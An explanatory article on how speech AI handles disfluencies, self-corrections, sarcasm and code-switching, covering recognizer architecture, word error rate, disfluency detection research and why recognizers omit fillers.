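# Disfluencies, self-corrections, sarcasm and code-switching in speech AI

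## How speech systems turn sound into text and answers

Speech AI is artificial intelligence that takes spoken language as input. The most familiar kind is the speech recognizer, which turns speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR). Audio language models take in sound directly and answer in text or speech. Voice agents carry out spoken requests, such as moving an appointment or booking a flight.

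In unrehearsed speech, people say "uh" and "um", repeat words, break off mid-word, and correct themselves. Linguists call these interruptions disfluencies. Speakers also sometimes use sarcasm, saying the opposite of what they mean, and people who share two languages often use both in one sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Developers train and score speech systems largely on clean, written-style text, and each of these habits causes problems at a different stage of processing. Following a recording through one current system shows where these problems arise.

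### From sound wave to transcript

Voxtral Transcribe 3 is a speech recognizer that the French company Mistral released in October 2026. It covers 53 languages and comes in two sizes. According to Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical post from December 2026, the model has an encoder, an adapter and a decoder, and follows the architecture of an earlier Mistral model. *Voxtral* (2025), the report on the earlier model, gives the figures for each step.

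The software first converts the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at different frequencies over time. Every 10 milliseconds, it measures the energy in each of 128 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitches. Each set of 128 measurements forms one column of the spectrogram, called a frame. This stage does not separate words from other sounds, so the frames also capture an "um", a cough or a rise in pitch.

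The encoder, a neural network, then turns the frames into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarize a short stretch of sound and its surroundings. It processes the recording in 30-second pieces, and each embedding can reflect both earlier and later sound within its piece. The encoder outputs 50 embeddings a second, so half an hour of audio would fill 90,000 positions in the language model's input. To shorten this, the adapter, a much smaller network, merges every four embeddings into one, leaving 12.5 a second, or one per 80 milliseconds. Mistral's engineers tried other rates on the 2025 model. Halving the rate again, to 6.25 a second, lowered accuracy on a French test by over 1%, while 12.5 did slightly better than 50 on a set of spoken questions. They guess that 80 milliseconds of sound holds about as much information as one unit of text.

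The decoder is a language model like those behind text chatbots, and Mistral started it from one of its existing text models. Its input is a sequence that begins with the audio embeddings, followed by optional instructions (terms likely to come up, a request for speaker labels) and a language tag, which the customer can supply or leave the model to predict. The decoder then adds the text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the audio and all the tokens so far, then picks one and adds it to the sequence. It stops when it picks the token that marks the end.

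Each token therefore depends on the preceding text as well as the sound. This usually helps: Mistral found that starting from a larger text model improved the transcription of medicine names, places and well-known people, where general knowledge can resolve unclear audio. But it also means that a sound can reach the decoder intact and still produce no token. An "um" lasting a third of a second fills about four embeddings at the decoder's input, but whether it appears in the transcript depends largely on whether the people who transcribed the training recordings wrote such sounds down.

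Live captions and voice agents need text before a recording ends. Mistral's realtime version of the recognizer uses the design from *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), in which the encoder draws only on past sound. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder outputs either part of a word or a "wait" token that prints nothing. The operator sets the delay between the sound of a word and its text. On a test in 13 languages, errors fell from 10.8 per hundred words at a delay of 240 milliseconds to 8.7 at 480 and 6.7 at 2,400. People take much longer than half a second to change their minds aloud, so "Thursday" can be on the screen, or on its way to a booking program, before "no, Friday" arrives. The newer realtime model also has a separate output for end-of-turn detection, which predicts whether the speaker has finished and the system may respond.

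### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript records words and punctuation. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality of a person's speech. "You're leaving" is a question when said with a rise at the end. "Tell me about it", said slowly with falling pitch, usually expresses weary agreement rather than a request for information. A question mark can show the rise in the first sentence, but ordinary written English has no mark for the tone of the second.

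The voice alone conveys more about some kinds of meaning than others. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used large speech and language models to estimate how much the audio reveals, and how much the text alone reveals, about whether a sentence is sarcastic, what emotion it expresses and whether it is a question. They studied speech from television and podcasts and measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For sarcasm and emotion, the audio carried more than ten times as much information as the text. The advantage was smaller for questions, which word order often marks already. The tenfold figure applies to sentences without the longer conversation around them. Someone reading "great, just what I needed" who knew that the speaker's flight had just been cancelled would have less need of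 the tone of voice.

### Cascades, audio language models and full-duplex systems

A speech recognizer only produces text. A system that answers needs more parts, and engineers can connect them in several ways, which differ in what information they pass along besides the words.

A cascade passes speech through separate parts in sequence, first a speech recognizer, then a text language model, and often a speech synthesizer that reads out the reply. The first ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), and the design is still in use. Mistral's *Voxtral 3*, the launch page for the Voxtral family, presents a toolkit for voice agents that joins transcription, reasoning, calls to outside software and synthetic speech in one pipeline. In its sample call, a patient gives a reference number as "4402... sorry, 4420 1187", and the agent looks up 4420 1187. This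 is a product demonstration, not a test. The language model in a cascade receives only the transcript, so it can act on the right number only if the recognizer has transcribed that number correctly, and the word "sorry" marks the first attempt as a mistake.

Text can carry words, punctuation and, if the developer asks for them, timestamps and speaker labels. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that a text interface discards prosody, overlapping speech and other nonverbal cues unless someone encodes them separately. It also gives the main argument for cascades, that engineers can inspect what passes between the parts and locate an error. OpenAI argues in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) that every handoff adds delay and another chance to lose the timing of a conversation. OpenAI was selling an alternative, but *Voice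 Agents* also lists accumulated delay among the drawbacks of cascades.

An audio language model feeds sound, in some numerical form, directly into the language model that composes the answer, without first making a transcript. The 2025 Voxtral is an example. A recognizer can have the same architecture, as Transcribe 3 does, and here the difference is in the training. Half of the 2025 model's audio examples paired a stretch of speech with its own transcript, which teaches transcription. The other half paired it with the text of whatever the speaker said next, which prepares the model to hold a conversation. Mistral used only the transcript pairs for Transcribe 3.

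An audio language model could in principle use everything in the sound, but what it can use depends partly on how the sound is represented as numbers. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces several generations of these representations. Some models, including Voxtral, feed continuous embeddings into the language model. Many others convert the sound into audio tokens from a fixed inventory, so that the language model can handle speech as it handles text. The audio tokens of 2020 and 2021 preserve what a person said but lose the speaker's identity and the prosody. A later kind, which grew out of audio compression, preserves the sound faithfully but makes the wording harder for a language model to learn. Newer schemes combine the two. One of them, Mimi, describes each 80-millisecond frame with eight codes, the first for the content and the other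 seven for acoustic detail. Models that take audio as input can therefore differ in how much of a speaker's tone of voice they receive.

A model may also receive the acoustic detail and make no use of it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, put this in terms of information. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to some task. The acoustic surplus of the task is

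$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where I is again mutual information. For the topic of a news story the surplus is close to zero, because the words suffice. For sarcasm or emotion the transcript falls short. Billa's hypothesis is that where the surplus is close to zero, an audio language model and a cascade with the same language model inside should give the same answers, down to the same mistakes.

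To test it, Billa paired Whisper, a widely used recognizer from OpenAI, with the language model inside each of three audio language models, then compared each of these cascades with its audio model answer by answer. On news topics, Ultravox and its cascade agreed almost completely (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa could also read words of the transcript from the models' internal states. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed with its cascade less, so the strength of the pattern varies by model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the news recordings used synthetic voices. The result is still a reason to check whether any given audio language model responds to the sound or has in effect transcribed it first.

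Cascades and the earlier audio language models work in turns, replying only after the user falls silent. Lu and colleagues describe the traditional rule, which counted about 300 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time. *Game-Time* (2025), a benchmark for timing in spoken conversation, distinguishes two kinds of full-duplex system. A dual-channel model processes the user's speech and its own side by side. A time-multiplexing model uses a predictor to choose from moment to moment between speaking and silence.

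Full-duplex operation gives a system access to timing, but not necessarily to tone of voice. The system can respond while the user is talking over it, murmuring "mhm" or pausing to think, whereas a turn-based system has to fit these events into a sequence of finished messages. Lu and colleagues found that more than a dozen recent systems are described as full-duplex, and that some of these are modular systems with a controller that stops the reply when the user interrupts. Such a system can still reduce everything the user says to plain text, which loses the tone.

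*D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that full-duplex models also often lag behind turn-based ones in general ability, and offers a method for converting a strong turn-based model into a full-duplex one. OpenAI's GPT-Live, the full-duplex model behind ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, can pass harder questions to a separate text model, which brings back a handoff like the one in a cascade.

### Word error rate

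Engineers judge recognizers mainly by word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recognizer's output with a reference transcript in the way that needs the fewest changes, and counts the changes:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words (in the reference but missing from the output), I the number of inserted words and N the number of words in the reference. Lower is better, and a recognizer that inserts many words can score above 100%. Mistral reports a WER of about 4% for the larger Voxtral Transcribe 3 on the FLEURS test, averaged over 45 languages, compared with 15% to 16% for Whisper large-v3. For Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, the test counts characters instead of words. The speakers in FLEURS read prepared sentences aloud, so a low score is little evidence of how accurately a recognizer transcribes spontaneous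 speech.

Suppose a caller says "book the Thursday uh no the Friday flight". This is a self-correction, in which the speaker replaces earlier words with words that mean something different. The reference transcript has eight words, and two recognizers each output four of them.

| Reference | book | the | Thursday | uh | no | the | Friday | flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | book | the | Thursday | – | – | – | – | flight |
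| Output B | book | the | – | – | – | – | Friday | flight |

Outputs A and B each have four deletions and no other errors, so both score 4/8, or 50%, even though B is what the caller wants and A books the wrong day. The scores are equal because the formula gives every word the same weight. A language model later in a cascade could not detect the mistake in A either, because "book the Thursday flight" is a valid request with no trace of a correction.

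The score also depends on the kind of reference. The eight-word version is a verbatim transcript, which keeps every um, repeat and cut-off word. A clean transcript, edited into written style, would read "book the Friday flight". Against those four words, output B scores 0% and output A scores 25%, for one substitution. A recognizer that wrote down all eight words exactly as the caller said them would have four insertions and a WER of 100%. A clean reference therefore separates the right booking from the wrong one, but it gives the verbatim output the worst score of the three.

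In this example, the words alone are enough to determine the answer if enough of them reach the transcript. Other habits of speech depend on other parts of the signal, which a system can instead lose in the decoder, at the handoff from speech to text, in end-of-turn detection, or in the language model that interprets the request.

| Phenomenon | Example | What carries its meaning | Stage at which a system can lose it |
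|---|---|---|---|
| Filled pause (filler) | "book the, um, Friday flight" | The hesitation sound and its place in the sentence | Decoder, if it outputs no token for the sound |
| Silent pause | "my number is 4420 ... 1187" | The length of the silence, and whether the sentence so far is complete | End-of-turn detection, if the system counts the silence as the end; handoff to text, which seldom records how long a silence lasted |
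| Repetition | "book the the Friday flight" | The second copy of the word, and the rhythm around it | Decoder, if it outputs the word once |
| Cut-off word | "book the Thurs- the Friday flight" | The fragment and the abrupt stop after it | Decoder, if it omits the fragment or completes it to "Thursday" |
| Self-correction | "book the Thursday uh no the Friday flight" | The order of the two versions, and the "uh no" between them | Decoder, if it drops the replacement or the "uh no"; language model, if it acts on the version the speaker took back |
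| Sarcasm | "Great, another delay", in a flat, slow voice | The clash between the words and the prosody or the situation | Handoff to text, which drops the prosody; audio language model, if it relies on the words alone |
| Code-switching | "Book the flight para el viernes" (for Friday) | The words of both languages, and the point where one gives way to the other | Decoder, if it continues in the first language and translates or misspells the second |

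## What disfluencies are made of and how programs find them

When a speaker breaks off and starts again, the words usually follow a regular order. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt described this order in 1983, and the speech scientist Elizabeth Shriberg based a classification of disfluencies on it in her thesis, *Preliminaries to a Theory of Speech Disfluencies* (1994). Programs that clean up transcripts still rely on this order.

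### The three parts

*End-to-End Speech Recognition and Disfluency Removal* (Jamshid Lou and Johnson, 2020) uses the example "I want a flight to Boston uh I mean to Denver". The words the speaker takes back, "to Boston", are the reparandum. The speaker stops after them, at the interruption point. An optional interregnum, here "uh I mean", comes next. The repair, "to Denver", replaces the reparandum. Deleting the reparandum and the interregnum leaves the intended sentence, "I want a flight to Denver".

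Simpler disfluencies leave some of these parts empty. Shriberg (2001), in *To 'errrr' is human*, gives these examples from American telephone conversations:

| Type | What the speaker said | Reparandum | Interregnum | Repair | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled pause | "uh we live in Dallas" | – | uh | – | we live in Dallas |
| Repetition | "all the the tools" | the | – | the | all the tools |
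| Substitution | "any health cover- any health insurance" | any health cover- | – | any health insurance | any health insurance |
| Restart | "it's I could get it where I work" | it's | – | – (a new sentence follows) | I could get it where I work |

The types describe only how the wording changes. Replacing "Thursday" with "Friday" and replacing "health coverage" with "health insurance" are both substitutions, though the second hardly changes the meaning. Shriberg avoided sorting disfluencies by cause because the cause is often impossible to establish.

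Deletion can also remove information the listener needs. Heeman and Allen (1994), in *Detecting and Correcting Speech Repairs*, give the example "Peter was ... well ... he was fired". Removing the reparandum and the "well" leaves "he was fired", which doesn't identify who "he" is.

According to Shriberg, neither inspection of recordings nor listening experiments found the distinctive sound at the interruption point that researchers had hoped programs could detect. There are weaker cues, such as the length of the last syllable before the break. Speakers tend to stretch it when they are hesitating and usually cut it short, sometimes in the middle of a word, when they have noticed a mistake. In one recording of "all of the the family things", the first "the" is much longer than the second and trails off in a creaky voice.

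Phrases such as "I mean" and "sorry" are not dependable cues either. Eklund and Shriberg (1998), in *Crosslinguistic Disfluency Modeling*, found an "uh" or such a phrase in fewer than 20% of the repairs in two collections of American English. Filled pauses such as "uh" were the most common of these expressions, and they occurred more often alone than in a repair. A program that looked for "uh" or "I mean" would therefore miss most repairs and raise many false alarms.

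### How often people are disfluent

Shriberg counted about 6 disfluencies per 100 words in Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, and about the same in AMEX, a set of calls to American Express travel agents. Some Switchboard speakers had three times the average rate. Some speakers mostly repeat words, while others mostly abandon sentences and start over. Those who start over talk faster, and Shriberg suggests that they may get ahead of their own planning. Self-corrections are less common than disfluencies in general. Nakatani and Hirschberg cite studies that found self-corrections in about 10% of spontaneous utterances.

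People who spoke to a computer in ATIS, another collection of travel requests, produced only 0.8 disfluencies per 100 words. They pressed a button to talk, so they could plan the whole request first. Many of them also saw the recognizer's mistakes on a screen and began to speak more carefully. Eklund and Shriberg used Swedish recordings made without the button, in which people phoned a supposed travel computer that a hidden person was operating. Those callers produced 5.9 disfluencies per 100 words, compared with 6.4 in Swedish calls to human agents. The tasks differed somewhat, but the button and the cautious speech probably account for much of the low ATIS figure. Someone talking to a voice agent with an open microphone is likely to produce closer to 6 disfluencies per 100 words than 0.8.

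Longer utterances have more places for something to go wrong. If every word has the same chance *b* of passing without a disfluency, and the words are independent of one another, then an utterance of *n* words is fluent with probability

$$P(\text{fluent}) = b^{\,n}$$

*SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) gives *b* = 0.9453 for the AMEX calls, citing Shriberg (1996), *Disfluencies in Switchboard*. At that value, a ten-word utterance has a 57% chance of being fluent, and a twenty-word utterance has a 32% chance. Utterances of thirteen or more words are more likely than not to contain a disfluency.

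Eklund and Shriberg's counts for the same calls allow a rough check of the formula. They found 594 disfluencies in 11,592 words, or 5.1 per 100, close to the 5.5 that the formula implies. At the average sentence length of 6.6 words, the formula predicts that 31% of sentences will contain a disfluency, but 24% did. Part of the gap arises because sentences vary in length (420 of the 1,755 were a single word), and averaging the formula over short and long sentences gives a lower prediction than applying it to the average length.

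The rest of the gap probably comes from assuming that words are independent. Disfluencies cluster, which leaves more sentences without any than if they were evenly scattered. The 594 disfluencies fell in only 423 sentences. Heeman and Allen found similar clustering in a different set of conversations, where 67% of repairs were in the same speaker's turn as another repair, on average within six words of it.

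Position also matters. In the AMEX calls, the chance of a filled pause was 12.3% at the start of a sentence and 1.2% at each later word. Shriberg also found that the rate per word rises in longer sentences, both at the start and further in, so no single value of *b* fits every length. The formula describes a large set of calls fairly well but is unreliable for any particular sentence.

Lee and colleagues use the formula to make synthetic callers for testing voice agents. It determines which of a caller's sentences will contain a disfluency, and their software then picks one of six types with equal probability. In the real AMEX calls, 59% of disfluencies were filled pauses and 20% were repetitions. The synthetic callers therefore say "um" too rarely and correct themselves too often, which makes the test harder than ordinary calls.

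### What listeners gain from disfluencies

Experiments from the early 2000s found that people use disfluencies as they listen. In *How Listeners Compensate for Disfluencies in Spontaneous Speech*, Brennan and Schober (2001) asked people to pick out shapes on a screen, following instructions that were either fluent or interrupted, like "move to the yel- uh, purple square". People chose the right shape faster after the interrupted version, measured from the start of the word "purple", and were no less accurate. They made fewer errors when they had heard less of the wrong word. Brennan and Schober concluded that the "uh" helped by giving listeners time to cancel "yellow".

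In Fox Tree's *Listeners' Uses of Um and Uh in Speech Comprehension* (2001), people listened for a target word in recordings of spontaneous speech. Fox Tree had cut the "uh" or "um" out of some copies and left it in others. In both English and Dutch, people recognized the word faster when an "uh" came before it. An "um" made no difference.

*The Old and Thee, Uh, New* (Arnold, Tanenhaus and colleagues, 2004) tracked people's eyes as they followed instructions about objects on a display. After a plain "the", listeners tended to look at an object the speaker had already mentioned. After "thee, uh", they tended to look at a new one as soon as they heard the beginning of the noun. Naming something for the first time takes more effort, so a hesitation is a reasonable clue that the speaker is about to name something new. In a 2007 follow-up, Arnold and colleagues found that hesitations also drew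 listeners' eyes toward objects that are hard to name. The effect disappeared when listeners believed the speaker had a disorder that made even ordinary objects hard to name, which suggests that listeners were reasoning about why the speaker had hesitated.

Researchers disagree about whether speakers mean to send this information. Clark and Fox Tree argued in *Using Uh and Um in Spontaneous Speaking* (2002) that the two sounds are English words like any others, and that speakers choose "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a long one. Their main evidence came from British conversations in which trained transcribers had marked the pauses by ear. O'Connell and Kowal (2005) instead used software to measure the pauses in six media interviews with Hillary Clinton. Most instances of "uh" and "um" had no silent pause after them, and when a pause did follow, its length did not reliably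 depend on which sound came before it. They studied only one practised public speaker, but the result casts doubt on pauses judged by ear.

The listening experiments cannot settle this dispute, because listeners can learn something from a filled pause whether or not the speaker meant to convey it, just as an onlooker can infer from a limp that someone's leg hurts. The position of filled pauses is ambiguous evidence too. They cluster at the start of sentences, where a speaker may want to hold the floor but also has the most left to plan. Both sides can agree that the sound carries information about the speaker's state, and for a machine that matters more than the dispute.

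That information may include emotion, although the evidence is weaker. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) had 18 people describe the speaker's emotions in 80 Switchboard passages with several disfluencies each. Each person heard the recording, read a verbatim transcript or read a clean one. Readers of the clean transcripts rated sadness 0.29 higher and fear 0.21 higher than readers of the verbatim ones, on a scale from 0 to 5. But when the answers were grouped another way, negative emotions were more common for the verbatim transcripts (39% of labels, against 34%). The effect on emotion is therefore small, and its direction depends on the measure. A more consistent result was that people agreed less often about the speaker's overall mood when disfluencies were present (61% of the time, against 67%).

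### Matching words across the interruption

Deleting disfluencies is still useful. They make transcripts tiring to read, and an unfinished phrase can cause errors in programs that translate or analyze sentences, because these programs usually learn from written text. The methods below were mostly designed for verbatim transcripts, but current speech recognizers often leave some disfluencies out of their transcripts.

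Levelt proposed a rule that listeners might use to find where the reparandum begins. In part, they take the first word after the interruption and look back for its nearest earlier copy. For "to Boston uh I mean to Denver", this correctly finds the first "to". Heeman and Allen report that the rule gave the right answer for 50% of the repairs Levelt studied, a wrong answer for 2%, and no answer for the rest. The rule also assumes the listener already knows where the interruption is.

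Heeman and Allen's own program also had to find the interruption. They developed it on conversations in which two people planned freight shipments, one of them playing a computer assistant. The program read a transcript word by word and looked for several clues: a cut-off word, an expression such as "um" or "I mean", a word that recurred within a short distance, or two neighboring words of the same grammatical category. A program that used only cut-off words and expressions like "um" would have missed at least 41% of the repairs. Together, the clues picked up 708 of 725 repairs in the development data, but they also flagged a lot of fluent speech.

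After finding a clue, the program worked out which words to delete by pairing words before the interruption with words after it. In "I think we need to uh I need", the "uh" marks a possible interruption. The program first rejects pairing the two copies of "I", because four words lie between them, not counting the "uh", and the limit for a first pair is three. It accepts the two copies of "need", which have only "to" and "I" between them. It then rejects the two copies of "I" again, because two words separate "I" from "need" before the interruption and none do after it, and the program has a rule reflecting that speakers seldom drop words when they repeat themselves. It pairs the second "I" with the remaining candidate, "we", because both are pronouns directly before "need". The reparandum is therefore "we need to", and deleting it and the "uh" leaves "I think I need".

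A statistical filter then classified each candidate as a real repair or not. Using only the words, the program found and corrected 80% of the 142 repairs in new conversations. That figure excludes restarts, which the program did not attempt because they give it no words to pair.

Some errors came from treating repairs as a separate problem. In his doctoral thesis, *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers*, Heeman points out that "okay" can begin a new sentence, introduce a repair, or be part of a sentence, as in "that's okay". A program cannot determine which without also identifying where sentences end. He therefore built a language model that predicted the words, repairs and sentence boundaries together. In *Statistical Language Modeling for Speech Disfluencies*, Stolcke and Shriberg (1996) described a related model that predicted each word from the words before it,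 with the disfluencies edited out. After "a flight to Boston uh I mean to", such a model can predict a city because "a flight to" appears many times in its training data.

### The repair as a rough copy

Hand-written pairing rules are brittle, and in 2004 Mark Johnson and Eugene Charniak replaced them with probabilities, in *A TAG-Based Noisy-Channel Model of Speech Repairs*. A noisy-channel model assumes that the speaker had a clean sentence *X* in mind and that some process distorted it into the words *Y* that came out. The program looks for the clean sentence that best explains the words:

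$$\hat{X} = \arg\max_X \; P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

A language model estimates the first factor, *P(X)*, which is the probability that someone would say the clean sentence. The second, *P(Y | X)*, is the probability that the clean sentence would come out as the words on the transcript. Johnson and Charniak's main idea was that a reparandum is a rough copy of its repair. Their model generates the reparandum from the repair, one word at a time, by copying a word, swapping it for another, adding one or leaving one out. Because a reparandum resembles its repair, generating one lowers the probability only a little.

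The sentence "I want a flight to Boston uh I mean to Denver" has two possible readings. Either the speaker intended "to Denver" and took back "to Boston", or the speaker intended "to Boston to Denver" and only the "uh I mean" is a disfluency. The probabilities in this example are round numbers for illustration. After "a flight", "to Denver" has a probability of 1 in 1,000, while "to Boston to Denver" has a probability of 1 in 10 million because a second destination rarely comes straight after a first. A repair begins at any given point 1 time in 20, the speaker copies the word "to" 1 time in 2, and "Denver" turns into "Boston" 1 time in 50. Multiplying these last three probabilities gives 1 in 2,000.

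| Intended words | Probability of the intended words | Probability that they come out this way | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| to Denver | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| to Boston to Denver | 1 in 10 million | close to 1 | about 1 in 10 million |

The phrase "uh I mean" contributes the same factor to both readings, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The repair is about five times as likely as the other reading, so the program deletes "to Boston".

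Lines drawn between the corresponding words in a repair cross each other, because the first "to" goes with the second "to" and "Boston" goes with "Denver". The grammars that computers ordinarily use for sentences can handle nested pairs, like brackets inside brackets, but not pairs that cross. Johnson and Charniak therefore used a more powerful kind, a tree-adjoining grammar, which is the "TAG" in their title.

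The idea fails when nothing has been copied. Suppose a caller says "I want a flight to Boston uh how much is the bus", having given up on flying. None of the first six words resembles anything in the second part, so the model has to generate all six from scratch, which makes this reading very improbable. The other reading, that the caller wants a flight and is also asking about the bus, is grammatical, so the program will probably keep the words about the flight. Even a person reading the transcript could not be sure which was meant, although someone who heard the call might have noticed the caller's voice trail off.

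Fluent speech can also look like a rough copy. "A flight from Boston to Denver" has a preposition and a city twice in a row, just as the repair does. The language model prevents the mistake here because "from Boston to Denver" is a common way to describe a flight.

### Word-by-word tagging and end-to-end removal

Later programs dropped the assumption of copying and instead label every word "keep" or "delete". In the example, they would label "to Boston uh I mean" "delete" and all the other words "keep". A neural network learns to assign these labels from transcripts labeled by people, mainly 1,126 Switchboard conversations. It can use the words on both sides of the one it is labeling, and it can learn signs of a restart other than repetition. By 2020 the best of these programs were built on language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

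A tagger still depends on the transcript it receives. As an alternative, Jamshid Lou and Johnson tested a recognizer that learns to turn disfluent speech directly into a clean transcript. They trained two versions of the same recognizer on the same recordings. One learned from verbatim transcripts, and its output went to a tagger. The other learned from clean transcripts, in which "I want a flight to Boston uh I mean to Denver" appeared as "I want a flight to Denver".

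Since WER combines all kinds of errors, they scored the two kinds of words separately. The fluent error rate is the number of errors among the words that should stay, divided by the number of such words. The disfluent error rate is roughly the share of the unwanted words that fail to disappear. These are the results for the most accurate recognizer design at removing disfluencies, on Switchboard test conversations:

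| System | Fluent error rate | Disfluent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer trained on verbatim transcripts, no tagger | 10.5% | 95.2% |
| The same recognizer, followed by the tagger | 12.1% | 22.2% |
| Recognizer trained on clean transcripts | 11.6% | 24.0% |
| Human transcript, followed by the tagger | 2.7% | 17.7% |

A model trained on clean transcripts removed about three quarters of the disfluent words without a separate step for finding them. The tagger removed slightly more but damaged more of the fluent words. Even when given a perfect transcript, it missed more than a sixth of the disfluent words.

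The two systems failed in different ways. One speaker said "I've been to a couple o- I've been to a few games before". In the system with a tagger, the recognizer transcribed the beginning as "I bent a couple", so the two attempts no longer looked alike, and the tagger kept both. The recognizer trained on clean transcripts got this sentence right, but it kept both halves of "it's pretty small it's pretty small", an exact repetition that the tagger caught easily.

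Restarts were the hardest type here too. The recognizer trained on clean transcripts kept 35% of the disfluent words in restarts, compared with 26% in corrections and 22% in repetitions. The 35% is a loose estimate because the sample had only 11 restarts, but it is consistent with the results of both earlier methods.

When this kind of recognizer deletes the wrong half of a correction, readers can't detect the error from the output, just as they can't in "book the Thursday flight". A pipeline with a tagger still has the verbatim text to check.

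### Language models as editors

Large language models make it possible to skip the special training and ask for a clean version of a transcript. Teleki, Janjur and colleagues (*Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in SpeechLLM Backbones*, 2025) used a benchmark called DRES to test how well this works. They gave the models human transcripts of Switchboard conversations, so that recognition errors could not interfere, and asked them to delete the disfluencies and change nothing else.

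DRES compares the words a model deleted with the words human annotators marked. Precision is the share of the model's deletions that were correct. Recall is the share of the marked words the model deleted. In "I want a flight to Boston uh I mean to Denver", the annotators would mark five words. A model that returned "flight to Denver" would delete those five and three others, giving it a recall of 100% and a precision of 63%. A model that removed only the "uh" would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%.

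The models fell into four groups, which Teleki and colleagues call editing policies. Some deleted too little and others too much. A third group did both, leaving in disfluencies while removing fluent words, and a fourth made few errors of either kind. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were in this accurate group. Many small models did badly, though not all in the same way. The models that deleted too much included o4-mini and a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, both reasoning models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Larger models in a family scored higher than smaller ones but usually fell into the same group.

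Teleki and colleagues attribute the excess deletions to training that rewards models for capturing a text's meaning rather than preserving its wording. This is plausible, since a summary of a conversation is often more useful than a faithful copy. But they compared finished models that differ in many ways, and only a few were reasoning models, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

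Language models were good at removing reparanda, which had been hard for earlier programs, but worse at removing "uh", "you know" and "I mean", which had been easy for them. Teleki and colleagues suggest that such expressions are rare in the written text used to train language models. Several models that could handle about four sentences at a time began to delete fluent words when given a whole conversation, even though it fitted easily within their input limit.

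Fine-tuning on the task raised the F-score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 22 points, to above 90 out of 100, for both GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model from Meta. But on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's score on a school mathematics test fell by 0.35, and the Llama model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 0.25. A company that only wants transcripts could accept these losses, but a company whose voice agent uses one model for both editing and answering could not.

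DRES counts any rewriting as an error, but *Mind the Pause* (2026), a study of Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, argues that systems which only delete words cannot rebuild a fluent sentence from what is left. Its method trains a language model to write out the corrected sentence and penalizes the model for producing words known to be disfluent. The penalty improved the match with human-corrected sentences by a modest 1.97 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlapping words and phrases. A model that is free to rewrite can also lose words that the speaker meant.

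For spoken commands, Teleki and colleagues recommend models that delete too little rather than too much, to protect the nouns and verbs in a request. In "book the uh Friday flight", a model can leave in the "uh" without harm, but it must keep "Friday". If the caller corrects "Thursday" to "Friday", however, such a model may leave both days in the transcript, and the next program then has to work out which one the caller wants.

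## Why speech recognizers leave out ums, repeats and cut-off words

A program can find disfluencies in a transcript only if the speech recognizer wrote them down, and most recognizers omit many of them. In *Automatic Disfluency Detection from Untranscribed Speech*, Romana, Koishida and Mower Provost (2023) measured this loss on the Switchboard telephone conversations by calculating the word error rate separately for fluent words and for words that annotators had marked as disfluent.

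| System | WER, fluent words | WER, disfluent words |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, trained on audiobooks | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Whisper (small version), as released | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Whisper (small version), fine-tuned on Switchboard | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Microsoft Azure, as sold | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The wav2vec model made many errors throughout, but Whisper's were concentrated in the disfluent words, where it got 71 out of 100 wrong. After two training passes through verbatim Switchboard transcripts, Whisper got only 16 out of 100 disfluent words wrong and also improved on the fluent ones. The recordings therefore contained enough information and the network was large enough to use it, so the original errors had to come from something Whisper had learned.

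### Transcripts that were clean before training began

A recognizer learns to write what human transcribers wrote. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings and transcripts from the web. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* that most large collections of this kind consist of edited, fluent text. If a speaker says "book the um Friday flight" and the transcript reads "book the Friday flight", training on this pair raises the probability of "Friday" after "the" and lowers that of "um", even though the "um" is clearly audible.

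Some collections instead keep disfluencies in their transcripts. *VAANI* (2026) describes a collection of speech from India whose transcribers must keep every "um", write "I have I have got the book" in full, and mark stutters with hyphens, as in "w-w-went". The transcripts of TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, keep repetitions but omit fillers and cut-off words. A recognizer trained on a mixture of such collections gets no indication of which rule each transcript follows.

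In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) trained copies of a mid-sized Whisper model on data in which the share of verbatim transcripts ranged from 0% to 100%. When the share was between about 15% and 85%, the copies transcribed disfluencies in some places and left them out in others, and users could not control which. All three researchers work at nyra labs, an Austrian company that develops verbatim recognizers.

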